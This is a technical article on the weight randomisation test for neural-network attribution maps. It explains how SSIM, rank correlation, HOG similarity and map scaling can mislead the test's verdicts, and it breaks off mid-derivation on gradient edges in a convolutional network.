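# Why similarity scores such as SSIM can mislead when attribution methods are tested with randomised weights

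## The weight randomisation test and how its scores are read

An attribution method explains a single output of a trained neural network by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For a photograph, the scores form an array with one number per pixel, which people usually view as a heat map over the picture. This array is an attribution map, though many papers call it a "saliency map" or "explanation".

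The maps matter because a network can reach the right answer for a bad reason. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map with its highest scores on the snow would expose the fault, if the map reflects the network and not just the photograph.

An attribution map can't be checked against a correct one, because nobody has a correct one. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, and the classifier's single score for a class can be divided among them in infinitely many ways that add up to the same total. Wang and colleagues add that "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition to narrow the choice. Researchers can delete part of the image and see how the output changes, but deletion also damages the image, so it is hard to tell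 whether the output fell because the deleted part mattered or because of the damage. They therefore test maps against conditions that any good map should meet, although a map can meet them and still be useless.

The weight randomisation test checks whether an attribution map reflects what a network has learned. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what it has learned. Replacing them with random numbers should greatly change a map that reflects this learning. The tester computes the map before and after the replacement and measures how similar the two are, often with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score developed for judging image quality. Low similarity counts as a pass, whereas in most benchmarks a higher score is better.

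### Seven attribution methods

Here, $f(x)$ is the score that a classifier gives to one class for an input image $x$, and $x_i$ is the value of one pixel. The classifier is a stack of layers, most of which pass their results through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Seven attribution methods appear repeatedly in the experiments on the test.

- Gradient: $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the class score changes when the pixel changes slightly.
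- Gradient times input: the same quantity multiplied by the pixel value, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$.
- Integrated gradients: $(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually plain black, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
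- SmoothGrad: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}E(x+g_n)$, the mean of $N$ maps $E$ (usually gradient maps) for copies of the image with random noise $g_n$ added.
- Guided Backpropagation: the gradient with one extra rule. On the way back through each ReLU, the method also sets negative gradient values to zero.
- Grad-CAM: $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \omega_k A_k)$. The $A_k$ are the channels of the last convolutional layer, each a small grid showing where in the image some feature occurs, and $\omega_k$ is the average gradient of $f$ over channel $k$. The result is coarse, so a variant called Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover detail.
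- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP): $R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}R_j$. The method starts from $f(x)$ at the output and divides it up backwards, layer by layer. Neuron $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed, which is the activation $a_i$ times the weight $w_{ij}$. Versions of LRP differ in how they treat positive and negative contributions and in the small terms they add to keep the division stable.

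Several of the listed methods overlap. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both contain the image as an explicit factor, called the input multiplier. Wang and colleagues report that the common version of LRP, labelled ε after its stabilising term, equals gradient times input up to a scaling factor if one ignores that term, so it belongs in the same group. Part of each of these maps comes directly from the image, whatever the weights are. Guided Backpropagation and LRP both use modified backpropagation, which means that they send a quantity other than the ordinary gradient back through the network.

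### The procedure

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, proposed the test in a short workshop paper from Google Brain, and the group published a longer version later that year. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a trained classifier and an image, and compute the attribution map for one class.
2. Replace some or all of the weights with random draws, for instance from a narrow normal distribution around zero.
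3. Compute the map again with the same method, for the same image and the same class.
4. Measure the similarity of the two maps, and average it over many images.

Step 2 comes in several versions. In top-down (or cascading) randomisation, the tester randomises the output layer, then the output layer and the one below it, and so on towards the input, measuring similarity at every stage. In independent-layer randomisation, the tester randomises one layer at a time while all the others keep their trained weights. Full randomisation replaces all the weights at once, and the top-down version also ends with every layer randomised. *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists these three along with a bottom-up order, which starts from the input layer. The order matters because in the top-down version the classifier's output becomes meaningless at the first stage, while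 the layers nearest the image keep their trained weights until near the end.

The test is meant to catch methods whose output does not depend on the network's weights. An edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions between light and dark, is an extreme example. It needs no training and uses no network, so its output for a given photograph stays the same when a classifier's weights are randomised, and the similarity is a perfect 1. In the longer 2018 paper, the group compared an edge detector's output with real attribution maps and found them strikingly alike. They also warned of confirmation bias. The edges of a bird lie where a viewer expects the evidence for "bird" to lie, so an edge map can be mistaken for an account of how the network recognised the bird. Comparing maps from trained and randomised weights will reveal this mistake, which looking harder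 at the picture will not.

A map that doesn't depend on the model scores 1, but other maps can score near 1 too. Most of the trouble with the test comes from treating a score near 1 as proof that the map doesn't depend on the model.

A second difficulty is that a high score means passing in some papers and failing in others. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports "degradation", defined as one minus the absolute correlation between the two maps, so a high value means passing. A correlation of 0.1, for example, gives a degradation of 0.9. Because the definition uses the absolute value, two partly opposite maps with a correlation of −0.5 get the same degradation as two partly similar maps with a correlation of 0.5. Wording can mislead even when a paper uses the usual similarity score. When Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022)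 write in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that noise achieves high scores in the test, they mean that it does well because its SSIM is low.

### The 2018 results

The 2018 experiment mainly used Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The group randomised it from the top in 17 stages, one block of layers at a time, replacing filter weights, biases and normalisation parameters. They ran the same test on smaller networks for two sets of small grey-scale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). One of the smaller networks was convolutional and reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on the digits; the other was fully connected and reached 98.7 per cent. In a companion test, the group trained the network on shuffled labels and did not randomise its weights afterwards.

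The workshop paper had used one measure, Spearman rank correlation, on 200 images per dataset. Rank correlation compares the order in which two maps place the pixels, from most to least important. The longer version used four measures:

- rank correlation of unsigned maps, in which absolute values replace the scores, so that strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it look the same;
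- rank correlation of signed maps, which keep the two apart;
- SSIM;
- HOG similarity, the correlation between histograms of edge directions computed from the two maps.

The group computed SSIM and HOG similarity only for the ImageNet photographs, since both measures suit natural images better than digits on a black background. To find how unrelated maps score, they compared gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated-gradients maps with pure random noise. The averages were within 0.005 of zero on all four measures. They did not test how high the similarity would be for a method that does depend on the weights but is applied to the same photograph before and after the weights are randomised.

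Adebayo and colleagues reached different conclusions in the two versions. In the workshop paper, they concluded that networks with random weights give maps "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks, and they described the gradient and integrated gradients as remarkably consistent while much of Inception v3 was already random. In the longer paper, the gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The group later published an erratum in its *sanity checks saliency* code repository, withdrawing the claim that random weights leave Guided Backpropagation completely unchanged, but both methods still failed.

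The results for integrated gradients fell in between. In the map for one test photograph, of a small bird called a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised. SSIM and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high, but the signed rank correlation, computed from the same maps, dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The method would therefore fail the test if judged by SSIM but pass if judged by the signed correlation.

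Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, a reply to the workshop paper, had already made this point for the MNIST digits. Adebayo's group had found a correlation of nearly 1.0 for integrated gradients on these digits. When Sundararajan and Taly restored the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0 as the network became random. They were not neutral, since they had introduced integrated gradients, but the longer paper's own signed measure supports their point.

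Grad-CAM is the odder case because it passed despite its high SSIM scores. In the longer paper's plot of SSIM against the number of random blocks, it is at the top with Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and by SSIM alone it would have failed as they did. Its pass must rest on the other measures and on how the maps looked, so the list of verdicts is not a summary of the SSIM plot.

### False alarms and false passes

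These results show that a similarity score can mislead in two ways. A false alarm is a high score for a method that does depend on the learned weights. A false pass is a low score caused by something other than the method's dependence on what the network learned.

Grad-CAM's SSIM looks like a false alarm. The method multiplies activations by gradients, both of which depend on the weights, and later measurements on other networks find almost no agreement between its maps before and after full randomisation. Integrated gradients on MNIST is a clearer case, because the method no longer appears to fail the test once the signs of the attributions are kept. Binder and colleagues point out that a method can fail the test for reasons other than being invariant to the model's parameters, though they do not dispute the premise that changing the parameters should change the explanation.

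A method can pass the test even if it ignores both the network and the image. If it fills each map with random numbers, two runs will produce unrelated maps with a similarity of about zero, which is the best result the test allows. A real method whose maps are noisy gets some of the same benefit. If a method involves no chance, a low score does show that the weights affected the map, since nothing else changed between the two runs, but it doesn't show that the map reflects anything the network learned.

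*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the check as necessary but not sufficient for calling a map an explanation. It is not sufficient because false passes are possible. An explanation of a trained model must depend on the weights, but a low similarity score is not necessary, because a map can depend on the weights and still score high.

### Dependence, degree and faithfulness

Papers use the similarity score to judge whether the map depends on the weights at all, how strongly it depends on them, and whether it is faithful, meaning that the pixels it ranks highest are the ones that drive the model's output. The score is good evidence only about whether there is any dependence.

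*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) stays close to that use. The paper introduces a method, SEAMS, whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector and might have been little more than that. When every parameter of the classifier was random, the new maps for 100 ImageNet images had a correlation of 0.278 with the old ones, and the regions they selected overlapped by only about 4 per cent. An edge detector would have scored 1 on both measures, which rules out the possibility that SEAMS merely traces edges. Binder and colleagues recommend treating the score this way, as a yes-or-no test for an effect of randomisation, and advise against using it to choose between two methods that both show an effect.

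Many papers go further and use the size of the score to measure how strongly an attribution depends on the weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) does so openly: it randomises the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier, and calls the version of its own method with the lowest similarity "best". It also cites the criticism by Binder's group and describes the test as a complementary diagnostic.

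The figures in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) show why a ranking of this kind is fragile. The paper compares maps from trained networks with maps from the same networks after full randomisation, averaged over 565 photographs. It uses unsigned rank correlation and HOG similarity but omits SSIM, citing the finding that input structure and activation scale can keep similarity scores deceptively high.

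| Method | VGG-16, rank correlation | VGG-16, HOG | ResNet-50, rank correlation | ResNet-50, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.233 | 0.214 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 |
| LRP (ε version) | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 |

Every value is far below 1, so all five methods depend on the weights. The rest of the table is hard to interpret. On VGG-16, LRP looks less sensitive to the weights than integrated gradients, but on ResNet-50, another standard classifier, it looks more sensitive on both measures. The gradient's rank correlation is about eleven times as high on ResNet-50 as on VGG-16, although the method is the same derivative in both. Some of that gap may come from ResNet-50's normalisation layers, which kept their trained values throughout.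 If so, the number partly reflects the network and the protocol, and one can't read it as a property of the method.

Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) applies the test to maps for a network that steers a car. The rank correlation with the original map fell to 0.44 partway through the top-down sequence, then rose to 0.56 with the whole network random. The paper concludes that the map depends substantially on the trained weights and attributes the remaining correlation to the geometry of the input. That may well be right, but someone who already distrusted the method could cite the same 0.56 as evidence that half the map has nothing to do with training, and there is no agreed threshold to settle the question. The rise from 0.44 to 0.56 fits neither reading well, because the map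 became more similar to the original as more of the network was randomised.

Faithfulness is a separate property, which researchers measure without changing the weights. An occlusion test hides the regions that a map ranks highest and records how far the trained model's output falls. If the map picked out what the model relies on, the output falls quickly. *Playing the Network Backward* includes a similar test, which alters pixels in the order of their scores and adds up the model's output along the way, so a lower total is better. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, the plain gradient had a rank correlation of −0.003 after full randomisation, which is a clear pass. But it scored 8.08 on the pixel test over the first 20 per cent of pixels, the worst result in the paper's main comparison. A version of LRP adapted to transformers had a higher correlation after randomisation,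 0.124, and the best pixel score, 6.43.

Binder and colleagues had found the same disagreement in convolutional networks in 2022. When they hid image regions and measured the effect on the model's output, Guided Backpropagation, which failed the 2018 randomisation tests, clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Occlusion tests are also flawed, since a half-blurred photograph is unlike anything the model saw in training, so this result does not prove that Guided Backpropagation is the better explanation. But it does mean that a method's rank in a randomisation test is a poor guide to whether its map shows what the trained model relies on.

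## What SSIM and the other similarity scores measure on an attribution map

In the 2018 experiments, the integrated-gradients maps kept a high SSIM while their signed rank correlation fell to about zero. Both scores were calculated correctly, but the two measures respond to different properties of a map, and the result also depends on how the tester rescales the map first. SSIM's formula also contains two constants that its designers found to matter little for photographs but that can determine the score of an attribution map.

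### The SSIM formula

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed SSIM to predict how people would rate the quality of a damaged picture. The standard measure at the time, mean squared error, averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels, and it can be the same for kinds of damage that look very different. The researchers altered a photograph of a boat in several ways, each with a mean squared error of 210. Changing every pixel's value by the same amount gave an SSIM of 0.99, while blurring, which looks much worse, gave 0.71.

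SSIM compares two images one small patch at a time. For a patch $A$ from one image and the patch $B$ at the same place in the other, the score is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{C_1+2\mu_A\mu_B}{C_1+\mu_B^2+\mu_A^2}\times\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_A^2}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average pixel values of the two patches, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances. The covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is positive when both patches are high in the same places, and negative when one is high where the other is low. The left-hand fraction, the mean factor, equals 1 when the averages agree. The right-hand fraction, the covariance factor, equals 1 only when the patches vary by the same amount in the same places. To compare whole images, a program slides a window over both, computes the score at every position and averages the results. The original version of SSIM used an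 11 by 11 pixel window with more weight on the centre.

The constants are $C_1=(0.01L)^2$ and $C_2=(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible pixel values, such as 255 for an 8-bit image. An earlier version of the index had no constants and became unstable in nearly flat regions, where the denominators approach zero. Wang, Bovik and colleagues called the values 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" but found that changing them made little difference. They validated the index on 344 compressed photographs that people had rated for quality.

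Attribution maps do not fit the 2004 definition of SSIM, which assumes that pixel values are never negative and that one image is a perfect original and the other a degraded copy. Attribution scores can be negative, and most of them may be close to zero. A map from a randomised network is also not a degraded copy of the map from the trained one.

SSIM can give odd scores even on ordinary images. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020), in *Understanding SSIM*, compared a black image with one that was 2 grey levels (out of 255) brighter. The difference is hard to see, but the score was low. The same step between white and nearly white scored almost 1. Two fine checkerboards, one the inverse of the other, scored −0.9964, although they can look identical at normal viewing distance. In other examples, scores were close to 1 along strong edges even though the error was spread evenly over the whole image.

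Some testers have nevertheless interpreted SSIM on attribution maps as they would when judging image quality. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts two maps as "similar enough" when their SSIM is at least 0.99, a threshold taken from a table of how similar photographs look to people. Under that rule, almost any change in a map counts as sensitivity to the weights, so false alarms are rare, but a method can pass with an SSIM of 0.98.

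### Four small patches

Testers usually scale attribution maps to run from −1 to 1 before computing SSIM. The range is then $L=2$, which gives $C_1=0.0004$ and $C_2=0.0036$. The following examples are calculated from the formula, not measured, and use patches of only four pixels.

Take the patch (0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2), which has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09.

- Against (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), it scores about 0.02. The means agree and the covariance is zero, so the score is $0.0036/0.1836$.
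- Against (0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8), it scores about −0.96. The means still agree, but each patch is high where the other is low.
- Against its own negative, (−0.8, −0.2, −0.8, −0.2), it scores about +0.96.

In the last result, every score has changed sign, so evidence for the class has become evidence against it, yet SSIM rates the patches as nearly identical. The covariance factor is −0.96, as in the previous example, but the means are now 0.5 and −0.5, so the mean factor is also about −1 and the product of the two factors is positive. This can't happen with non-negative images, because their mean factor is never negative.

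Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel of the first patch gives (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3), which has a mean of zero. This patch scores −0.96 against its own negative. Reversing every sign can therefore give almost the highest possible SSIM or almost the lowest, depending on whether the attributions in the patch average to zero. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed SSIM on signed maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the longer of their two papers, so a high score there does not establish that the signs survived.

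### Why faint patches score close to 1

The patches above have strong contrast, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Much of a real map can be far fainter. Consider two patches with a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 0.01 and no correlation at all. Their variances add up to 0.0002, and the formula gives

$$\frac{0+0.0036}{0.0002+0.0036}\approx 0.95$$

The patches have nothing in common except that both are faint. $C_2$ is 18 times the sum of the two variances and appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio is close to 1 whatever the covariance is. The next table repeats the calculation for patches of different contrast, all with a mean of zero. Identical patches would score 1 in every row.

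| Standard deviation of both patches | SSIM if uncorrelated | SSIM if exact opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | −0.16 |
| 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the bottom row, the scores for a perfect match and a perfect reversal differ by only about 0.1. A low-contrast patch will get a high similarity score whether or not randomisation changed its pattern, and a high score counts as a failure in this test.

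Smooth patches have the same problem, because a slow change from dark to light gives a small variance inside a small window. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared a dark-to-light ramp with its mirror image. The two slope in opposite directions, so the structure component of SSIM, which is essentially a correlation, should be close to −1. It was −0.90 for a ramp 16 pixels wide, but 0.86 when they stretched the same ramp over 256 pixels. Grad-CAM maps are coarse grids enlarged to the size of the photograph, so they change slowly from pixel to pixel, and the 2018 group used a window only 5 pixels wide. This may explain part of Grad-CAM's high SSIM in their experiments, but it can't explain all of it, because the mean factor would still fall wherever one map was clearly positive and the other was zero.

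The mean factor has the opposite fault near zero, where a small difference lowers the score sharply. Two flat patches with values of 0.80 and 0.85 score 0.998, but flat patches at 0 and 0.05 score only 0.14. A faint patch therefore scores high only if the local averages also agree to within a few hundredths. They often do when the values in both maps scatter evenly around zero, and always do when both maps are blank.

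Baker, Pinard and Hammerling (2022), in *On a structural similarity index approach for floating-point data*, found this effect in climate data, where rainfall rates include many values close to zero. They warn that when SSIM is applied directly to such numbers, the constants can dominate and give scores at or near 1 even for quite different datasets. In plots of rainfall before and after compression, replacing the factor 0.03 in $C_2$ with a very small number lowered the score for the same data from 0.99 to 0.75. They propose scaling both datasets to run from 0 to 1 and setting both constants to $10^{-8}$, which is enough to prevent division by zero. Their argument is not specific to climate data, although they did not test attribution maps.

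Scaling affects how many patches of an attribution map are faint. Suppose a map has 50,000 pixels, and their values scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, except for one pixel with a value of 100. To bring the map into the range from −1 to 1, the tester divides everything by 100. Nearly every patch then has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the map would get a similarity score of about 0.95 against an unrelated map with the same distribution of values. If the extreme pixel in each map were 20, the standard deviation would be 0.05 and the similarity score 0.42, so changing one pixel in 50,000 would move the result from an apparent failure to the middle of the range.

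Patches that are blank in both maps raise the average further, because when every attribution value is zero, only the constants remain in the formula and the patch's SSIM is exactly 1. If 70 per cent of the patches are blank in both maps and the rest have an SSIM of 0, the SSIM of the pair is 0.7. The average gives background patches as much weight as patches on the object, so agreement on blank patches can hide complete disagreement everywhere else.

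Testers must also choose the range $L$, which papers do not always report. If a tester scales maps from −1 to 1 but leaves $L$ at 1 instead of 2, both constants become four times smaller, and the uncorrelated patches in the bottom row of the table score 0.82 instead of 0.95. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that public implementations of SSIM also differ in performance. SSIM values from two papers are comparable only if the scaling, range, window and constants match.

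### Rank correlation, HOG similarity and mean squared error

Spearman rank correlation replaces each pixel's score by its rank in the map and then computes an ordinary correlation:

$$\rho(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(R(A),R(B))}{\sigma_{R(A)}\,\sigma_{R(B)}}$$

$R(A)$ is the list of pixel ranks for map $A$. The rank correlation between two maps is 1 when both put the pixels in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. Dividing a map by any positive number does not change the ranks, so rank correlation avoids SSIM's scaling problems.

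The price is that all information about size is lost. Take the four-pixel maps (0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03) and (0.90, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01). Both put nearly everything on the same pixel and differ only in how they order three negligible ones, yet their rank correlation is 0.2. In a map where a few hundred pixels carry the explanation and tens of thousands are close to zero, the order of the tiny values largely determines the result. SSIM errs in the other direction, since differences between faint patches barely affect it. Two unrelated maps with a standard deviation of 0.01 would have an SSIM of 0.95 and a rank correlation of about zero. (Exact zeros are another matter, because pixels that tie at zero in both maps can raise an unsigned rank correlation.)

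Rank correlation also doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would leave it unchanged, but shifting one finely detailed map sideways by a pixel could bring it close to zero. It is undefined for a constant map, where every pixel has the same score and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A tester who records 0 in that case would pass a method that returned only blank maps. With SSIM, two blank maps would score 1, so the method would fail.

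HOG similarity compares edges. HOG stands for histograms of oriented gradients, where "gradient" means the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the map, not the gradient of the network. The method divides each map into square cells, 16 by 16 pixels in the 2018 experiments, and adds up the change in each direction within each cell. It then joins these totals into one list per map and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists. An edge can move by several pixels within its cell with little effect on the result. The common form of the histogram also treats a step from dark to light like a step from light to dark, so a map and its negative have a HOG similarity of 1. HOG similarity is therefore useful for checking whether the outlines in a map survived, but it gives little information about which pixels scored highest or whether they counted for or against the class.

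Mean squared error keeps the sizes and signs that the other measures discard. It measures difference, so identical maps have an error of 0 and a large error means a pass. Without rescaling, it depends heavily on the units of the map, because a method with tiny scores has a tiny error however randomisation changes the pattern. Binder and colleagues therefore computed it on maps scaled to an average squared score of 1. Unrelated maps that average to zero then have an error of 2, and a map compared with its own negative has an error of 4.

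SSIM and mean squared error are closely related. The mean squared error between patches $A$ and $B$ equals $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\sigma_{AB}+(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2$, which uses the same five quantities as the SSIM formula. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller cite work in which the SSIM constants were set to zero and squared error, computed over the same small windows, accounted for between 93 and 100 per cent of the variation in SSIM.

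### Absolute values and scaling

Before comparing two maps, a tester must decide how to scale them and usually also decides whether to keep the signs of their values. Either decision can change the result of the test.

Taking absolute values can turn the lowest possible score into the highest. For example, the map (0.8, −0.6, 0.4, −0.2) and its negative have a rank correlation of −1 before taking absolute values and +1 after. Signs can also be lost before the map is finished. A colour photograph has three gradient values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Two common ways to combine them are averaging, which keeps the sign, and taking the length of the vector they form, which always gives a non-negative result.

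Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the map for two modified-backpropagation methods. They therefore computed SSIM twice, once with the new map and once with its negative, and reported the larger value. This can raise the similarity score but never lower it, so it makes a method more likely to fail the randomisation test. It is appropriate only if one regards a map and its negative as the same explanation.

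Three ways of scaling are in use or have been proposed.

**Dividing by the largest absolute value** scales a map to between −1 and 1 and leaves zero unchanged. Adebayo's group scaled their maps this way in their 2018 paper, and others copied the step. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) cites that paper for the scaling, which it applies before computing SSIM and rank correlation on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Adebayo's group acknowledged that the scaling discards some properties of a method, such as integrated gradients adding up to the model's output, but argued that this would not affect how people perceive the maps.

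Binder and colleagues object that scaling a map for display and scaling it for comparison are different tasks. A display needs only a bounded range of colours, but a comparison needs a stable unit, which the maximum does not provide. As one draws more values from a normal distribution, the average settles down but the maximum keeps growing, and the maximum varies far more from sample to sample than the middle of the distribution does. If one extreme pixel disappears after randomisation, every other pixel in the rescaled map changes.

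**Min-max scaling** subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so the map runs from 0 to 1. This meets SSIM's requirement for non-negative values, which is partly why Baker and colleagues chose it for their climate data. On a signed attribution map, however, it moves the zero point. If the scores run from −0.2 to 1 before randomisation and from −1 to 0.2 afterwards, a pixel with a score of zero becomes 0.17 in one map and 0.83 in the other. Background that was blank in both maps then scores 0.38 instead of 1. If both maps run from −1 to 1, scaling can make opposite values look similar. Patch averages of 0.2 and −0.2 become 0.6 and 0.4, and the mean factor rises from −0.99 to 0.92, so it barely reflects the reversal of sign.

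**Division by the root of the second moment** is the alternative that Binder's group recommends. The second moment is the average squared score, and the scaled map is

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}A_{h,w}^2}}$$

for a map of $H$ by $W$ pixels. Every pixel contributes to the divisor, so no single one controls it to the same extent. They preferred it to the standard deviation, which measures distance from the map's average, because that average has no particular meaning for gradient-based methods, whereas a score of zero means that the pixel contributed nothing.

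In the earlier map with one extreme pixel, the average squared score is about 1.2, so this scaling gives the ordinary patches a standard deviation of 0.91 instead of 0.01. With the same constants as before, uncorrelated patches would score 0.002 instead of 0.95, even though the method, the network and the maps are unchanged. However, a map scaled this way has no fixed range, so the tester still has to choose a value for $L$, which also sets the influence of the constants.

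### The 2018 calibration

Adebayo's group got the near-zero scores for unrelated maps by comparing attribution maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random masks, which are arrays of random numbers the same shape as a map. The average SSIM between attribution maps and masks drawn from a normal distribution was 0.00027 for gradients, 0.00018 for integrated gradients and 0.00023 for gradient times input. Pairs of random masks scored 0.00076 when drawn from a uniform distribution and 0.00023 when drawn from a normal one.

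Random masks have strong contrast everywhere, so these figures don't show that unrelated maps always have an SSIM of zero, or that anything well above zero means something has survived. In a mask of 299 by 299 normally distributed numbers, the largest is typically about 4.5 times the standard deviation, so scaling to the range from −1 to 1 leaves a standard deviation of about 0.22. Compared with a gradient patch whose standard deviation is only 0.01, such a mask gives a covariance factor of about 0.07, because the variance of the mask is much larger than $C_2$. Two unrelated gradient patches that faint would give 0.95. The calibration compared faint maps with strong masks and strong masks with each other, but never two faint, unrelated maps, which is the case where SSIM is misleading. Independent noise is also close to the most favourable comparison for SSIM, since Binder and colleagues proved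 that uncorrelated patches minimise the expected size of the score when negative covariance is excluded.

A later repetition has the same gap. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) used 100 pairs of random maps and a 7-pixel window, and found an average SSIM of 0.014 for uniform noise and 0.037 for normally distributed noise. Both are low, but the second is nearly three times the first. The formula predicts a higher score for normally distributed noise if both kinds were scaled by their largest value, because normally distributed noise then has less contrast.

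Pairs of real attribution maps that differ score much higher than pairs of random masks. Sixt and colleagues kept the trained weights and asked each method to explain a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The methods whose maps changed had SSIM values between 0.4 and 0.8, and the scores fell into the same two groups when they randomised the weights. Some of that similarity may be genuine, since both maps describe the same photograph. A tester who gets an SSIM of 0.5 and compares it with the 2018 figure of 0.0002 will conclude that much of the map survived randomisation, but 0.5 is within the ordinary range for methods that respond to the change.

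## How the input's own structure survives in the map

The weight randomisation test compares two maps of the same photograph, one made with the trained weights and one with randomised weights. Anything that passes directly from the photograph into the map will appear in both maps and raise their similarity score. This can happen because the method multiplies its result by the photograph, or because the gradient of a convolutional network can trace the photograph's edges even when the weights are random. In either case, the test can wrongly suggest that the method is insensitive to the weights.

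### An image times random numbers

The effect of the input multiplier is easiest to see in a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$. The gradient at pixel $i$ is $w_i$, so random weights turn the gradient map into white noise. Gradient times input gives $w_i x_i$, and integrated gradients gives $w_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$. With random weights, the picture is still present under the noise in both of these maps, because each is the image, or its difference from the baseline, with every pixel multiplied by a random number.

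Deep networks are not linear, but their gradients often look like noise, so Adebayo and colleagues simulated the same situation in the longer of their 2018 papers. They used two random vectors, $u$ and $v$, to stand in for the gradients of two unrelated networks, and multiplied an ImageNet photograph $x$ by each, pixel value by pixel value. They tried both normal and uniform random numbers and compared the two products on all their similarity measures. The photograph dominated the products, even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods of this type "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradients are noisy.

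A short calculation shows how much similarity to expect. Taking logarithms leaves the ranks of unsigned scores unchanged, and the logarithm of $|x_i u_i|$ is $\log|x_i|+\log|u_i|$. The two products share the first term and differ in the second. If the random numbers are normally distributed, the correlation between the logarithms of the two maps is

$$\frac{V}{V+1.23}$$

where $V$ is the variance of $\log|x_i|$ over the image and 1.23 is the corresponding variance for the random numbers. For an image with half its pixels at 0.5 and half at 1, the correlation is about 0.09. If the darker half is at 0.1 instead, it is about 0.52. (Rank correlations would differ slightly from these values.) The whole difference comes from the contrast of the photograph. If the tester keeps the signs, the expected correlation is zero for any image, because the random factors agree in sign as often as they disagree.

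SSIM can stay high even on signed maps. Suppose half of an image has a brightness of 0.8 and the other half 0.02, and two maps are made by multiplying the image by unrelated random factors. If the bright half of each map has a standard deviation of 0.22 after scaling, the dark half has one of 0.0055. These dark values are so small that the constants in the SSIM formula dominate, and patches there score about 0.98. Patches in the bright half score at most about 0.04 on average, so the overall SSIM is about 0.5 even though the random factors are unrelated. This would explain how integrated gradients could keep a high SSIM in the 2018 experiments while its signed rank correlation fell to zero.

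### Edges in the gradient itself

The plain gradient has no input multiplier, but it can still show the outlines of a picture. Adebayo's group demonstrated this with a network of one convolutional layer. The network slides a single filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights over a grey-scale image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up (sum pooling):

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big)$$

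Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's result is zero or more, so that the unit is active, and 0 where the ReLU blocks it. A pixel affects the output only through the nine units whose windows contain it, and only if they are active. Away from the border of the image, the gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

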